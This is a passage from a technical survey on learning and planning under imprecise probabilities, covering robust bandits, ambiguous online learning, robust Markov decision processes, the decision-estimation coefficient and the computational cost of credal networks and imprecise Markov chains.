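which means that v points in almost the same direction as x. Each round thus eliminates only a small cap of directions around the arm just played. With ε = 0.01, it takes more than 100 such caps to cover the sphere in three dimensions and about 90 million in eleven. Until the caps cover the sphere, there is still some hypothesis under which nature has kept to the rules and the learner has lost 0.01 in every round.

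The number of caps grows like ε^(−(D−1)/2). Over N rounds, nature can therefore keep ε at about N^(−2/(D−1)), and the total regret is of the order of

$$N \cdot N^{-2/(D-1)} = N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}.$$

The exponent is 0.5 for D = 5, 0.8 for D = 11 and 0.98 for D = 101. Kosoy proved a lower bound with this exponent for a family of equations that approaches these inequalities. The equations have one extra outcome coordinate, which takes up the slack in the inequality. S shrinks towards zero as the range of that coordinate does, so the example also shows that S is necessary. For inequalities of this kind, no exponent below 1 works in every dimension, even though the hypotheses need only D parameters.

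An equation is much more informative than an inequality. If the hypothesis were v·y = −½, the same outcome would eliminate every v except those at one angle to x, leaving a set with one fewer dimension. A modest number of informative averages can therefore determine the parameters. An inequality eliminates only the hypotheses that violate it, and nature can keep that set small.

### Why the learner needs to see more than its reward

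The framework lets the learner observe an outcome and not just a reward because hypotheses are restricted to equations. If the reward were the only observation, the possible means would form an interval. An affine subset of an interval is either a single point or the whole interval, so a hypothesis could only fix an arm's average reward exactly or leave it open.

One remedy is to treat the reward and its powers as separate parts of the outcome. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a hypothesis fixes the average of an arm's squared reward at 0.36. The arm's average reward can then be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.6, so the hypothesis guarantees an average of at least 0.36 using an equation rather than an inequality. The learner still receives only the reward itself.

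Observing more than the reward also helps the agent distinguish hypotheses. In the traffic example, with all lights at 30 seconds, a total wait of 6 fits 0.6 trips from the district and 0.1 on the crossing road. It fits 0.1 trips from the district and 0.35 on the crossing road equally well. In the second case, doubling the green time on the crossing road would reduce the worst-case wait to 5.5. Counting the trips distinguishes the two cases immediately.

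### When several labels can be correct

Learning can also be slow when hypotheses contain no probabilities at all. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studied prediction with hypotheses that allow several correct labels. In each round the learner sees an instance, predicts a set of labels, and then observes one label. A true hypothesis h gives the set h(x) of labels that can occur for each instance x. A prediction α is correct if the observed label y satisfies

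$$y \in \alpha \subseteq h(x).$$

The learner is overconfident if α omits the observed label, and underconfident if α includes a label that h excludes. The second condition prevents the learner from always predicting every label.

One application is forecasting the motion of a car with an unpredictable driver, where physics limits where the car can be a moment from now but does not determine it. Another is compressing a file that follows an unknown syntax. In Python, for example, "2=" at the start of a file can continue only with another equals sign, while "2==" can continue with "3" or "x" but not with "#".

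Kosoy proves that, for every hypothesis class with finitely many labels, the lowest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee over N rounds is either bounded by a constant, of order √N up to logarithmic factors, or equal to N. In classical online learning, where each instance has one correct label, only the constant bound and N occur.

A simple class shows where √N comes from. The labels are 0 and 1, and the instances are the natural numbers. For one unknown number k the label is always 1, and for every other number it can be either. If the learner predicts {0, 1} for k, it makes an underconfidence mistake that the label 1 does not reveal. If it predicts {1} for another number, nature can produce a 0.

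A reasonable strategy is to predict {0, 1} for each number until it has appeared m times with label 1 and never with 0, and then to switch to {1}. The learner makes at most m mistakes on k before it switches. Nature needs more than m rounds to provoke each overconfidence mistake, so there are fewer than N/m of those. The total is below

$$m + \frac{N}{m},$$

which is smallest at m = √N. Over 10,000 rounds, this comes to fewer than 200 mistakes. Kosoy's general lower bound implies that nature can force at least 100.

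The same lack of feedback affects finite classes. In the classical setting, a learner with 1,000 hypotheses can limit itself to nine mistakes by ensuring that each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses. In the ambiguous setting, the limit is one less than the number of hypotheses, and a learner using the first 1,000 members of the class above can be forced to make all 999 mistakes within a million rounds.

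The three groups match those in an older problem called *apple tasting*, where a learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Kosoy shows that every apple tasting problem translates into an ambiguous one with the same optimal number of mistakes. Randomising may reduce the number of mistakes by a constant factor, but it does not change the rates.

These results still require the class to contain a hypothesis that allows every observed label. Kosoy leaves the non-realizable case open and reports that preliminary attempts suggest the classical methods for it do not carry over.

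## Do the bounds extend to multi-step environments?

In most practical tasks, unlike in a robust bandit, an early decision affects which decisions the agent faces later. The standard model for such tasks is the *robust Markov decision process*, in which every combination of step, state and action has a credal set of distributions over the reward and the next state. Nature picks one distribution from the relevant set at each transition. Garud Iyengar published an influential treatment in 2005, as did Laurent El Ghaoui and Arnab Nilim. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the idea back to 1973.

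Write M(h, s, a) for the credal set at step h, in state s, after action a. If nature chooses separately at each transition and after seeing the action, backward induction gives the worst-case value of every state:

$$V_h(s) = \max_a \min_{\mu \in M(h,s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{(r,s') \sim \mu}\big[r + V_{h+1}(s')\big].$$

Suppose a robot has two steps to fetch a cup, which is worth 1. From the hall, it can take the back stairs or the main corridor, and either route leads to the kitchen or the lobby. The stairs lead to the kitchen with probability 0.6, and the corridor does so with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, depending on how people move. The robot finds a cup with probability at least 0.8 in the kitchen and at least 0.3 in the lobby. The stairs therefore guarantee an expected value of at least 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, while the corridor guarantees only 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, so the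 robot takes the stairs. A robot that used the midpoint of the corridor's interval, 0.7, would value the corridor at 0.65 and take it.

### Known sets, simulators and direct experience

This calculation is pure planning, because the robot already knows the credal sets, but the details of nature's role still matter. Grand-Clément describes an agent that repeatedly chooses between two doors, one of which always leads to a reward while the other never does. Nature decides once, at the start, which door is which. An agent without memory can do no better than choose at random, which finds the reward half the time. An agent with memory chooses at random once and is right from then on. This advantage disappears if the set is convex, because nature can then make each door lead to a reward half the time.

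Most research on learning in robust Markov decision processes concerns transfer from a simulator. For example, a robot might practise in a simulated building where the corridor leads to the kitchen with probability 0.7, while its designers assume that the real probability differs by at most 0.2. The credal set is a ball of known size around the simulator's distribution. The robot has to learn the centre of the ball from practice and find the policy with the highest worst-case value. Regret in this literature measures how far the worst-case values of the policies the robot tries fall short of that highest value, regardless of the rewards it collects in the simulator.

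Suppose a robot trained in a simulator sometimes ends up in the basement of the real building, which it can never reach in the simulator. It then has no data on what to do there. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) turned this difficulty into a lower bound. If a share ρ of the transition probability can shift to other states, some problems force a regret of order ρHK over K episodes of H steps, so the average regret per episode never shrinks. They avoid this by assuming that some state has a worst-case value of zero. The most harmful shift then sends the agent to that state, and the agent needs no data about other places it never visited. Under this assumption, their algorithm has a regret of order √K.

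Other work on simulators obtains bounds under different assumptions. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) gives a √K bound that grows with a ratio of how often the agent visits states under the worst-case dynamics to how often it visits them under the training dynamics. For environments that are linear in d known features, *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) cites a bound of order dH·min(1/σ, H)·√K, where σ is the size of the ball. This bound assumes that the training data cover everything relevant, and it is a factor of √H above the best known lower bound. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) replaces the number of states with a measure of how complex the learner's value estimates can be.

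Two papers also start from sets of a given size. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) places one ball around the transition probabilities of a nominal model, which may be a simulator, and another around its rewards. In *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026), several agents learn at once, and regret is the most that any of them could have gained in robust value by changing only its own policy.

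Appel and Kosoy study a harder problem, in which the agent learns in the real environment while nature is already choosing. The agent doesn't know the centre or shape of the credal sets. It has only a class of robust hypotheses, at least one of which is true. The closest precedent they cite is a 2013 paper by Lim, Xu and Mannor. Its learner also faces nature directly, but each credal set is either a single distribution or a set the learner knows in advance.

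### The decision-estimation coefficient

Appel and Kosoy's method builds on a general theory of learning with precise models, which Dylan Foster and co-authors introduced in 2021. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) refined the theory. In it, a learner should choose actions that either earn a good reward or reveal that its current belief is wrong. The *decision-estimation coefficient* measures how much regret a learner may have to accept in a round where it learns almost nothing.

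The theory measures information with the *Hellinger distance*. For distributions μ and ν over finitely many outcomes, its square is

$$D_H^2(\mu,\nu) = \tfrac12 \sum_o \big(\sqrt{\mu(o)} - \sqrt{\nu(o)}\big)^2.$$

For two coins that land heads with probability 0.5 and 0.6, this is about 0.005, and telling them apart takes on the order of 1/0.005 = 200 tosses.

Let M̄ be the learner's current belief, which predicts the outcome of each action, and let p be the distribution from which it draws its next action. As in the bandit setting, f_M(a) is the expected reward of action a under hypothesis M. For a class 𝓗 and a small number ε, the coefficient is

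$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H}, \bar M) = \min_p \max_{M \in \mathcal{H}} \Big\{ \max_{a'} f_M(a') - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}[f_M(a)] \ :\ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\big[D_H^2(\bar M(a), M(a))\big] \le \varepsilon^2 \Big\}.$$

The condition after the colon selects the hypotheses that predict nearly the same outcomes as the belief for the actions the learner is likely to take. The learner can hardly distinguish these hypotheses from the belief in a single round. It chooses p so that its regret is small even under the worst of them.

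For example, suppose the learner believes that each arm of a k-armed bandit pays 1 with probability ½. Under each hypothesis, one arm instead pays 1 with probability ½ + Δ, where Δ is small. If the learner picks arms uniformly, it tries the special arm with probability 1/k, so the expected squared distance is about Δ²/(2k). The condition then holds only if Δ is at most about ε√(2k), so the coefficient is about that size. With ε near 1/√T, the total over T rounds is of order √(kT), the usual rate for bandits.

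Foster and colleagues assume that the class contains the true model, and they use the belief that makes the coefficient largest. They proved that every learner then has a worst-case regret of at least about T times the coefficient at ε ≈ 1/√T. For a finite class, their algorithm achieves T times the coefficient at ε ≈ √(log|𝓗|/T), up to logarithmic factors. The gap between the two bounds comes from the log|𝓗| term, which reflects the difficulty of estimating which model is right.

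### Three changes for credal sets

A distance between two distributions treats them alike, but a belief and a robust hypothesis play different roles. If the belief is that a coin is fair and the hypothesis says that heads has a probability of at least 0.4, the hypothesis already allows everything the belief predicts. Appel and Kosoy therefore use a one-sided distance from a set Ψ to a set Φ:

$$D_H(\Psi \to \Phi) = \max_{\mu \in \Psi} \min_{\nu \in \Phi} D_H(\mu, \nu).$$

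The distance from Ψ to Φ is zero whenever Φ contains Ψ. The distance from a fair coin to a hypothesis that allows both a fair coin and a coin that always lands heads is therefore zero. The distance from that hypothesis to the fair coin is large, because the hypothesis includes the coin that always lands heads.

Regret also needs a new definition. A robust hypothesis guarantees only a minimum reward, and the learner may earn more. Since the learner doesn't know the true environment, Appel and Kosoy compare the worst-case value of M with the reward that the learner currently expects, f_M̄(a). Suppose M guarantees 0.6 on arm 1, its best arm, and the learner expects 0.8 there. Playing arm 1 has a regret of −0.2. This definition makes sense only if the learner's expectations are not too optimistic, which a separate part of the method must ensure.

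The final change softens the cut-off. In the original definition, a hypothesis whose squared distance is slightly above ε² has no effect on the coefficient, so the coefficient puts no limit on the learner's regret under that hypothesis. The *fuzzy* version lets such hypotheses count with a reduced weight. It replaces the choice of a single M with a choice of weights μ on the hypotheses, which may sum to less than one:

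$$\mathrm{dec}^f_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H}, \bar M) = \min_p \max_\mu \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{M,a}\big[\max_{a'} f_M(a') - f_{\bar M}(a)\big] \ :\ \mathbb{E}_{M,a}\big[D_H^2(\bar M(a) \to M(a))\big] \le \varepsilon^2 \Big\}.$$

Here M is drawn from the weights μ and a from p. A hypothesis at squared distance 2ε² can have a weight of one half, so half of its regret counts. For compact classes, this amounts to imposing a penalty of γ per unit of squared distance and choosing the best γ.

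### Estimations to Decisions

The algorithm, called *Estimations to Decisions* or E2D, turns any good method of prediction into a method of choosing actions. Each round has four steps:

1. An estimator predicts the outcome of every action, which gives the current belief.
2. The learner solves the minimisation in the fuzzy coefficient, over the hypotheses it has not yet rejected, to find p.
3. It draws an action from p and observes the outcome.
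4. It rejects every hypothesis whose total squared distance from the beliefs so far exceeds a fixed limit β.

Two numbers describe how good the estimator is. The first, β, is also the limit used in step 4. For any true hypothesis, the total expected squared distance from the beliefs stays below β with probability at least 1 − δ. The other number, α, limits optimism. With the same probability, the total reward the learner expected exceeds the total expected reward in the real environment by at most α. The regret bound is

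$$\mathrm{Reg}(\text{E2D}, M, T) \ \le\ 2T\,\mathrm{dec}^f_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H}) + \alpha + 2T\delta, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\beta/T},$$

where the coefficient without M̄ is its largest value over all beliefs.

In the proof, each round's regret is the sum of two parts: the amount by which the reward the learner expected fell short of the worst-case value, and the amount by which the learner overestimated the reward. The overestimates add up to at most α. To bound the shortfalls, let d be the squared distance between the belief and the true hypothesis in a given round. If d is at most ε², the shortfall is at most the coefficient. If d is larger, the true hypothesis can still have weight ε²/d, so the shortfall is at most d/ε² times the coefficient. In both cases, the shortfall is at most (1 + d/ε²) times the coefficient. The squared distances sum to at most β over T rounds, and β/ε²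 = T, which gives the factor 2T. The last term accounts for the small chance that the estimator fails.

### Predicting with a market

A Bayesian estimator cannot supply these beliefs, because a robust hypothesis assigns no single probability to an observation. Appel and Kosoy instead built the *robust universal estimator*, which works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has its own bettor with some initial wealth, and the market's odds are the learner's belief. For each action, the algorithm sets the odds to minimise the bettors' wealth-weighted average disagreement. A bettor's disagreement is the squared one-sided distance from the odds to that bettor's credal set.

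A bettor whose credal set already contains the market's distribution does not bet. Otherwise, it bets according to ν, the member of its set nearest to the market's distribution m. If outcome o occurs, the algorithm multiplies the bettor's wealth by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu(o)}{m(o)}} + D_H^2(m, \nu).$$

At the market's own odds, the average of this factor is exactly 1, so the bet is fair.

Suppose an action pays either 1 or 0. Bettor A believes the probability of a 1 is at least 0.7, and bettor B believes it is at most 0.4. Each has half the wealth. The odds that minimise their disagreement correspond to a probability of 0.552 of a 1, and the bets turn out as follows.

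| Outcome | A's wealth | B's wealth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.569 | 0.431 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.415 | 0.585 | 1 |

The combined payout is equal for both outcomes exactly when moving a little probability from one outcome to the other leaves the average disagreement unchanged, which is the case at the minimum. If A's hypothesis is true and the real probability is 0.7, A's wealth grows by about 4.5% per round on average at these odds. This growth cannot continue, because no bettor can own more than the total wealth, so the odds have to move towards the set that A's hypothesis allows.

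These bets do not prevent overestimated rewards, because a hypothesis's bettor has no reason to bet against a prediction that its credal set allows. The algorithm therefore adds a pessimistic bettor, which gains whenever the reward is lower than the market's estimate. If the market keeps overestimating the reward, this bettor profits steadily until the estimate falls. Another bettor, with negligible wealth, treats all outcomes as equally likely so that no outcome ever has zero odds.

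The limits on wealth translate into limits on error:

$$\beta \le \ln\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}, \qquad \alpha \le \sqrt{T}\,\Big(2\sqrt{\ln 2} + \sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\Big).$$

The pessimist starts with about half the wealth, and each of the other bettors with 1/(2|𝓗|). A hypothesis's bettor can therefore multiply its wealth by at most 2|𝓗|, which is where the logarithm comes from. With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.001, β is about 14.5, however long the learner continues. Over a million rounds, α is about 5,400, or 0.0054 per round. The bound on β is close to the one for Bayesian prediction with precise hypotheses, so imprecision loosens the bound only slightly here.

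When the hypothesis class is infinite, the algorithm covers it with finitely many hypotheses and widens their credal sets slightly, so that at least one widened hypothesis is true. If covering the class to within a distance ε takes about (1/ε)^D hypotheses, then β grows like D log T.

The market resembles *Garrabrant induction*, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Traders bet on the statements, and the method sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk. Appel and Kosoy name this work as an inspiration, along with Kosoy's 2017 theorem on forecasting with incomplete models. Both earlier results describe only what happens in the limit, whereas the robust universal estimator has explicit error bounds after any number of rounds. E2D uses the estimator's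 predictions to choose actions.

### What the lower bound settles

Appel and Kosoy also proved a lower bound on regret in terms of the fuzzy coefficient, but it does not match the upper bound. The table compares the two bounds for different rates at which the coefficient may shrink, ignoring estimation error and logarithmic factors.

| Coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
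|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | does not apply |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

The bounds still determine which classes are learnable at a power-law rate, meaning with regret of order T^q for some q below 1. E2D achieves such a rate if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and there is an estimator whose α and β grow no faster than T^r for some r below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no learner can achieve a power-law rate. The best exponent for a learnable class often remains unknown. For example, if the coefficient shrinks like ε^(1/2), the best exponent could be anywhere from 1/2 to 3/4. Foster and colleagues' upper and lower bounds for precise models are much closer together.

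### A better bound for linear bandits

The general theorem improves on Kosoy's earlier bound for linear robust bandits. For that setting, Appel and Kosoy show that the fuzzy coefficient is at most

$$16\,R\,\Big(\frac1S + 1\Big)\sqrt{D_W D_Z}\ \varepsilon \ln(1/\varepsilon),$$

with the same quantities as before: D_Z is the dimension of the parameter space, D_W the number of equations, R the generalised condition number and S the sine of the smallest angle. The estimator's β is of order D_Z log T. Inserting ε = √(β/T) gives a regret of order

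$$D_Z\,\Big(\frac1S + 1\Big) R \sqrt{D_W T}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The factor D_Z² has become D_Z, which is ten times smaller in the earlier example of a patient's medicines, where D_Z is 10. The constants are not small, however, since the 16 above and the factor of 2 in the general theorem already multiply to 32.

### The bound for episodes

For multi-step tasks, Appel and Kosoy apply the theorem by treating a policy for a whole episode as one action, so T is the number of episodes. Nature may base each choice on all earlier events, including those in the current episode.

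The difficulty is that a credal set can have any convex shape, so no finite number of parameters describes all robust Markov decision processes. Appel and Kosoy solve this with much simpler hypotheses. For each step and state, such a hypothesis recommends one action and makes a single claim about it:

$$\mathbb{E}[r + g(s')] \ge c,$$

where r is the immediate reward, g assigns a number to each possible next state s′, and c is a constant. It makes no claim about any other action.

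In the robot example, the stairs are the recommended action in one such hypothesis. It sets g to 0.8 for the kitchen and 0.3 for the lobby, and c to 0.6, and includes similar claims about the kitchen and the lobby. This hypothesis is true whenever the full model is true, and it guarantees the same 0.6. It omits the corridor because the robot can secure its worst-case value without knowing how people behave there. Every robust Markov decision process in the class has a simplified counterpart like this, so a learner with low regret on the simplified hypotheses has low regret on every process in the class.

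For these hypotheses, a modified version of the fuzzy coefficient is of order ε√(HSA), where S is now the number of states and A the number of actions. A specially built market keeps β to the order of HS², up to logarithmic factors. Multiplying T by the coefficient at ε = √(β/T) gives

$$\sqrt{HSA} \cdot \sqrt{HS^2\,T} = H\sqrt{S^3 A T}.$$

The previous best bound, from Tian and colleagues' work on games with hidden moves, is of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3) once T is at least H³SA. Part of the difference between the bounds comes from how rewards are scaled. Tian and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at every step, so an episode can yield up to H. Appel and Kosoy assume that nature can always keep the expected total reward per episode to at most 1. Dividing the older bound by H puts both on the same scale. The table gives the resulting regret per episode for H = 10, S = 10 and A = 4, without constants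 and logarithms.

| Episodes | Appel and Kosoy | Tian and colleagues, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| 100 million | 0.063 | 0.074 |
| 10 billion | 0.0063 | 0.016 |

The newer bound improves the rate of learning, but it is lower than the older one only when T exceeds about S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes here. With many states, the older bound is better for any realistic number of episodes. Tian and colleagues' algorithm is also computationally efficient, unlike Appel and Kosoy's.

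### Are the two problems the same?

Appel and Kosoy describe the problem of Tian and colleagues as a special case of their own, because nature in a robust Markov decision process acts like an opponent in a game. Liu and colleagues object that the √T bound does not apply to the game of Tian and colleagues, in which both players move at once, because the bound uses the lower benchmark of an opponent who can respond to the learner's current action.

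The difference can be large. Suppose each player picks 0 or 1 and the learner wins 1 for a match. If both move at once, choosing at random guarantees the learner an expected reward of one half. If the opponent responds to the learner's choice, the benchmark is 0, so low regret against it guarantees no reward. The learner could treat each of n coin biases as a separate action, so that the opponent responds only to the bias. But rounding to the nearest bias then loses about T/n, and the regret bound grows to the order of √(nT). Balancing the two gives n ≈ T^(1/3) and a bound of order T^(2/3), the rate that Tian and colleagues had already achieved.

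Whether a learner can achieve √T in the game with simultaneous moves remained open until November 2026. *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* gives an algorithm whose regret over K episodes is of order

$$H^{3/2} S \sqrt{AK},$$

where S now counts the states of all steps together and each step can cost up to 1. The bound holds even for the empirical Nash value, which is a stricter benchmark than the minimax value. The best known lower bound is of order H√(SAK), so a gap of √(HS) remains.

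The same paper explains why earlier algorithms could not improve on regret of order K^(2/3). Because the learner cannot see its opponent's actions, these algorithms estimate each state's value from past results, and the estimates lag when the opponent changes its behaviour. Suppose a state's loss is 0 in the first 990,000 of a million episodes and 1 in each of the last 10,000. The running average never exceeds 0.01, so the estimates for the last 10,000 episodes add up to less than 100, while the actual losses add up to 10,000. Giving more weight to recent episodes shortens the lag but makes the estimates noisier, and the best compromise with a fixed weighting still has regret of order K^(2/3).

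The new algorithm keeps many candidate tables of future costs, each with its own policy, and learns which tables to trust. Like Appel and Kosoy's simplified hypotheses, the tables describe only how good each state is, not the transition probabilities. The number of tables grows exponentially with the number of states, so the algorithm is practical only for very small problems.

An opponent that rarely changes its policy is easier to handle. Liu and colleagues had already found an algorithm whose regret, ignoring other factors, is at most of order √(LK) if the opponent switches policy L times, and never worse than order K^(2/3). The algorithm does not require L in advance. Appel and Kosoy's bound does not adapt in this way, but it allows nature to respond to each action as the learner takes it, which the game with simultaneous moves rules out.

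## What does computing with credal sets cost?

Evaluating one gamble with a credal set takes little computation, but the amount grows when the agent has to reason about many variables, plan over many steps, or learn which hypotheses are true. A regret bound limits how much reward a learner loses but doesn't limit its computation time. The general algorithm of Appel and Kosoy, for example, is not computationally efficient.

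### One belief

When there are finitely many outcomes, an agent can compute the natural extension with a *linear program*, which minimises or maximises a linear function under linear constraints. The variables are the probabilities p(x) of the outcomes. For a gamble g and priced gambles f₁, …, fₙ, the program is

$$\text{minimise } \sum_x p(x)\,g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_x p(x) f_k(x) \ge \underline{P}(f_k) \text{ for every } k, \quad \sum_x p(x) = 1, \quad p(x) \ge 0.$$

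In the running example, the linear program minimises 10p(a) − 5p(c) while keeping p(a), p(b) and p(c) at or above 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The solution is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), which gives the same value as before, −0.5. Every solvable linear program has a *dual*, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual maximises the price that a portfolio of priced gambles can justify, and its solution is the earlier portfolio of 15 tickets on a and 5 on b.

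Known algorithms solve linear programs in time polynomial in the number of variables, constraints and input digits. Other basic tasks also reduce to linear programs. Checking coherence takes one program per priced gamble, because prices that avoid sure loss are coherent exactly when natural extension leaves them unchanged. To condition on an event with positive lower probability, an agent can search for the price that solves the generalised Bayes rule by repeatedly halving an interval. Twenty programs narrow the price to within a millionth of the gamble's range.

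The choice of algorithm makes some difference to running time. *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* compares three methods on randomly generated gambles. One of the paper's linear programs has an optimal value of zero if the agent avoids sure loss and is unbounded below otherwise, so some methods can stop as soon as they reach a negative value. On this program, the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner of the feasible region, can make many moves without progress. On large problems, an improved interior-point method was at least three times faster than the alternatives.

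Listing the corners of a credal set, as some programs do, can take far more computation. Probability intervals on ten outcomes produce at most 1,260 corners, according to *Normal cones corresponding to credal sets of lower probabilities* (2022), but the number can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. *Information Fusion on Belief Networks* (2020) gives an example with 20 outcomes, each with a probability of at most 0.1. Every corner gives 0.1 to ten outcomes and zero to the others, so there are 184,756 corners. With 40 outcomes and a limit of 0.05, there are about 138 billion. The lowest expected value is still easy to find, by giving the maximum probability to the half of the outcomes with the lowest payoffs.

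A linear program avoids listing the credal set's corners, but it still needs one variable per outcome. Thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion combinations of answers, so an agent that reasons about many questions needs a more compact model.

### Networks of variables

A *Bayesian network* uses a graph to represent the joint distribution of many variables. Each variable has arrows coming from its parents, and the network stores a distribution for that variable given each combination of its parents' values. The product of these local distributions is the joint distribution. A *credal network* replaces each local distribution with a credal set.

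With credal sets, the arrows in a network can have more than one meaning. Under *strong independence*, every corner of the joint credal set is an ordinary Bayesian network built from one member of each local set. This suits the sensitivity analysis reading, in which a single precise network is correct. Under *epistemic irrelevance*, once the agent knows the values of a variable's parents, learning about the variable's non-descendants does not change the credal set for that variable. Individual distributions in the joint set may still make the variable depend on those non-descendants.

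The two concepts can lead to different prices. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which two coins each land heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5, and a ticket pays 1 if they match. The ticket's lower prevision is 0.5 under strong independence and 5/11, or about 0.455, under epistemic irrelevance. The worst distribution under epistemic irrelevance gives two heads a probability of 2/11 and each other combination 3/11. The first coin then lands heads with probability 0.4 if the second does and 0.5 if it doesn't. Both probabilities lie in the permitted interval, so the agent cannot exclude this dependence.

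The table shows the complexity of computing a lower conditional expectation. In a tree, each variable has at most one parent. In a polytree, variables may have several parents, but at most one path connects any two variables. A hidden Markov model is a chain of hidden states, each with its own observation.

| Structure | Bayesian network | Credal network, strong independence | Credal network, epistemic irrelevance |
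|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model, predicting the last state | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Tree | polynomial | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Polytree | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Any graph | NP-hard | NP^PP-hard | NP^PP-hard |

A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. NP-hardness matters only if P differs from NP, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. It does not depend on the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic (October 2026) posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, where 2^o(n)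 means the running time grows more slowly than any exponential function of n. Neither result gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so P versus NP remains open and the NP-hardness results stand.

The class NP^PP is harder still. It contains the problems a computer could solve by guessing an answer and checking it with a subroutine that can perform inference in any Bayesian network. *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012) proves that inference under strong independence is complete for this class. Such inference is therefore as hard as finding the most probable joint value of chosen variables in an ordinary Bayesian network while averaging over the others.

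In a tree under epistemic irrelevance, a different member of a local credal set may apply for each combination of earlier values, so the agent can find the worst case one variable at a time. Strong independence requires the same member throughout, which links the choices on different branches and makes the worst case harder to find. Even in a small network, these choices can combine in many ways. *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (2012) gives a polytree with 4¹⁸ potential corners, or about 69 billion.

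Some cases are easier than the table suggests. Under strong independence, the 2U algorithm handles polytrees of yes-or-no variables in polynomial time. Mauá and co-authors showed in 2012 that, also under strong independence, an algorithm can approximate the answer as closely as desired in polynomial time if each variable has few values and the graph is sufficiently similar to a tree. Fast approximations may lose too much information, however. In *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*, Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025) replaced the local credal sets in a chain with belief functions, for which fast methods exist. They compared the results with exact ones, which are tractable for chains, and found that the intervals were often too wide to be useful.

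### Markov chains

An *imprecise Markov chain* describes a system that moves between states, with a credal set of next-state distributions for each current state. Nature may choose a different member at every step, and its choice may depend on the whole history. Because the choice in one state does not restrict the choice in another, the agent can work backwards. *Imprecise Markov chains and their limit behaviour* (2008) develops this method, which repeatedly applies the *lower transition operator*

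$$(\underline{T}f)(x) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{T}_x} \sum_y p(y)\,f(y),$$

where $\mathcal{T}_x$ is the credal set for state x.

Suppose a working machine has a probability between 0.8 and 0.9 of working the next day, and a broken one has a probability between 0.3 and 0.6. The lower probabilities of working tomorrow are then 0.8 and 0.3. Each further day adds only two small minimisations, one for each starting state. For the day after tomorrow, these give lower probabilities of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70 for a machine that works now and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45 for a broken one. A day later, the lower probability for a machine that works now is 0.65.

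Gambles on a whole path are harder, because the direct method considers each possible history separately. For three states and 20 time points, this means about 1.7 billion optimisation problems. T'Joens, Krak and colleagues (2019), in *A Recursive Algorithm for Computing Inferences in Imprecise Markov Chains*, avoid this when the payoff has the form

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n) = g(x_1) + h(x_1)\,\tau(x_2,\dots,x_n)$$

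and the remaining payoff τ splits up in the same way. The amount of computation then grows linearly with the number of time points. Many useful quantities have this form, including the average of a payoff over time, the probability of reaching a given state, and the expected time until the system reaches it.

Inference about the past is less convenient. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (Škulj, 2025) shows that, under strong independence, reversing every precise chain in an imprecise model generally produces a collection of chains that no credal set of starting distributions and transition matrices can represent. Škulj instead uses credal sets over pairs of successive states. Linear programs can then compute lower expectations of payoffs that depend on two steps.

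### Planning with known credal sets

A robust Markov decision process adds actions to an imprecise Markov chain. If it has no fixed end, the agent can discount later rewards by a factor γ below 1 per step. The earlier formula for backward induction then becomes the *robust Bellman equation*

$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in M(s,a)} \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \Big].$$

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward and M(s, a) is the credal set for the next state. *Robust value iteration* starts with any guess for V and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side. If linear inequalities define the credal sets, each sweep solves one small linear program per state and action, so 100 states and 4 actions require 400 programs. Each sweep multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ. Reducing the error a thousandfold therefore takes at most 66 sweeps when γ is 0.9 and 688 when it is 0.99.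 Grand-Clément points out that most algorithms for ordinary discounted problems also have running times that grow with 1/(1 − γ).

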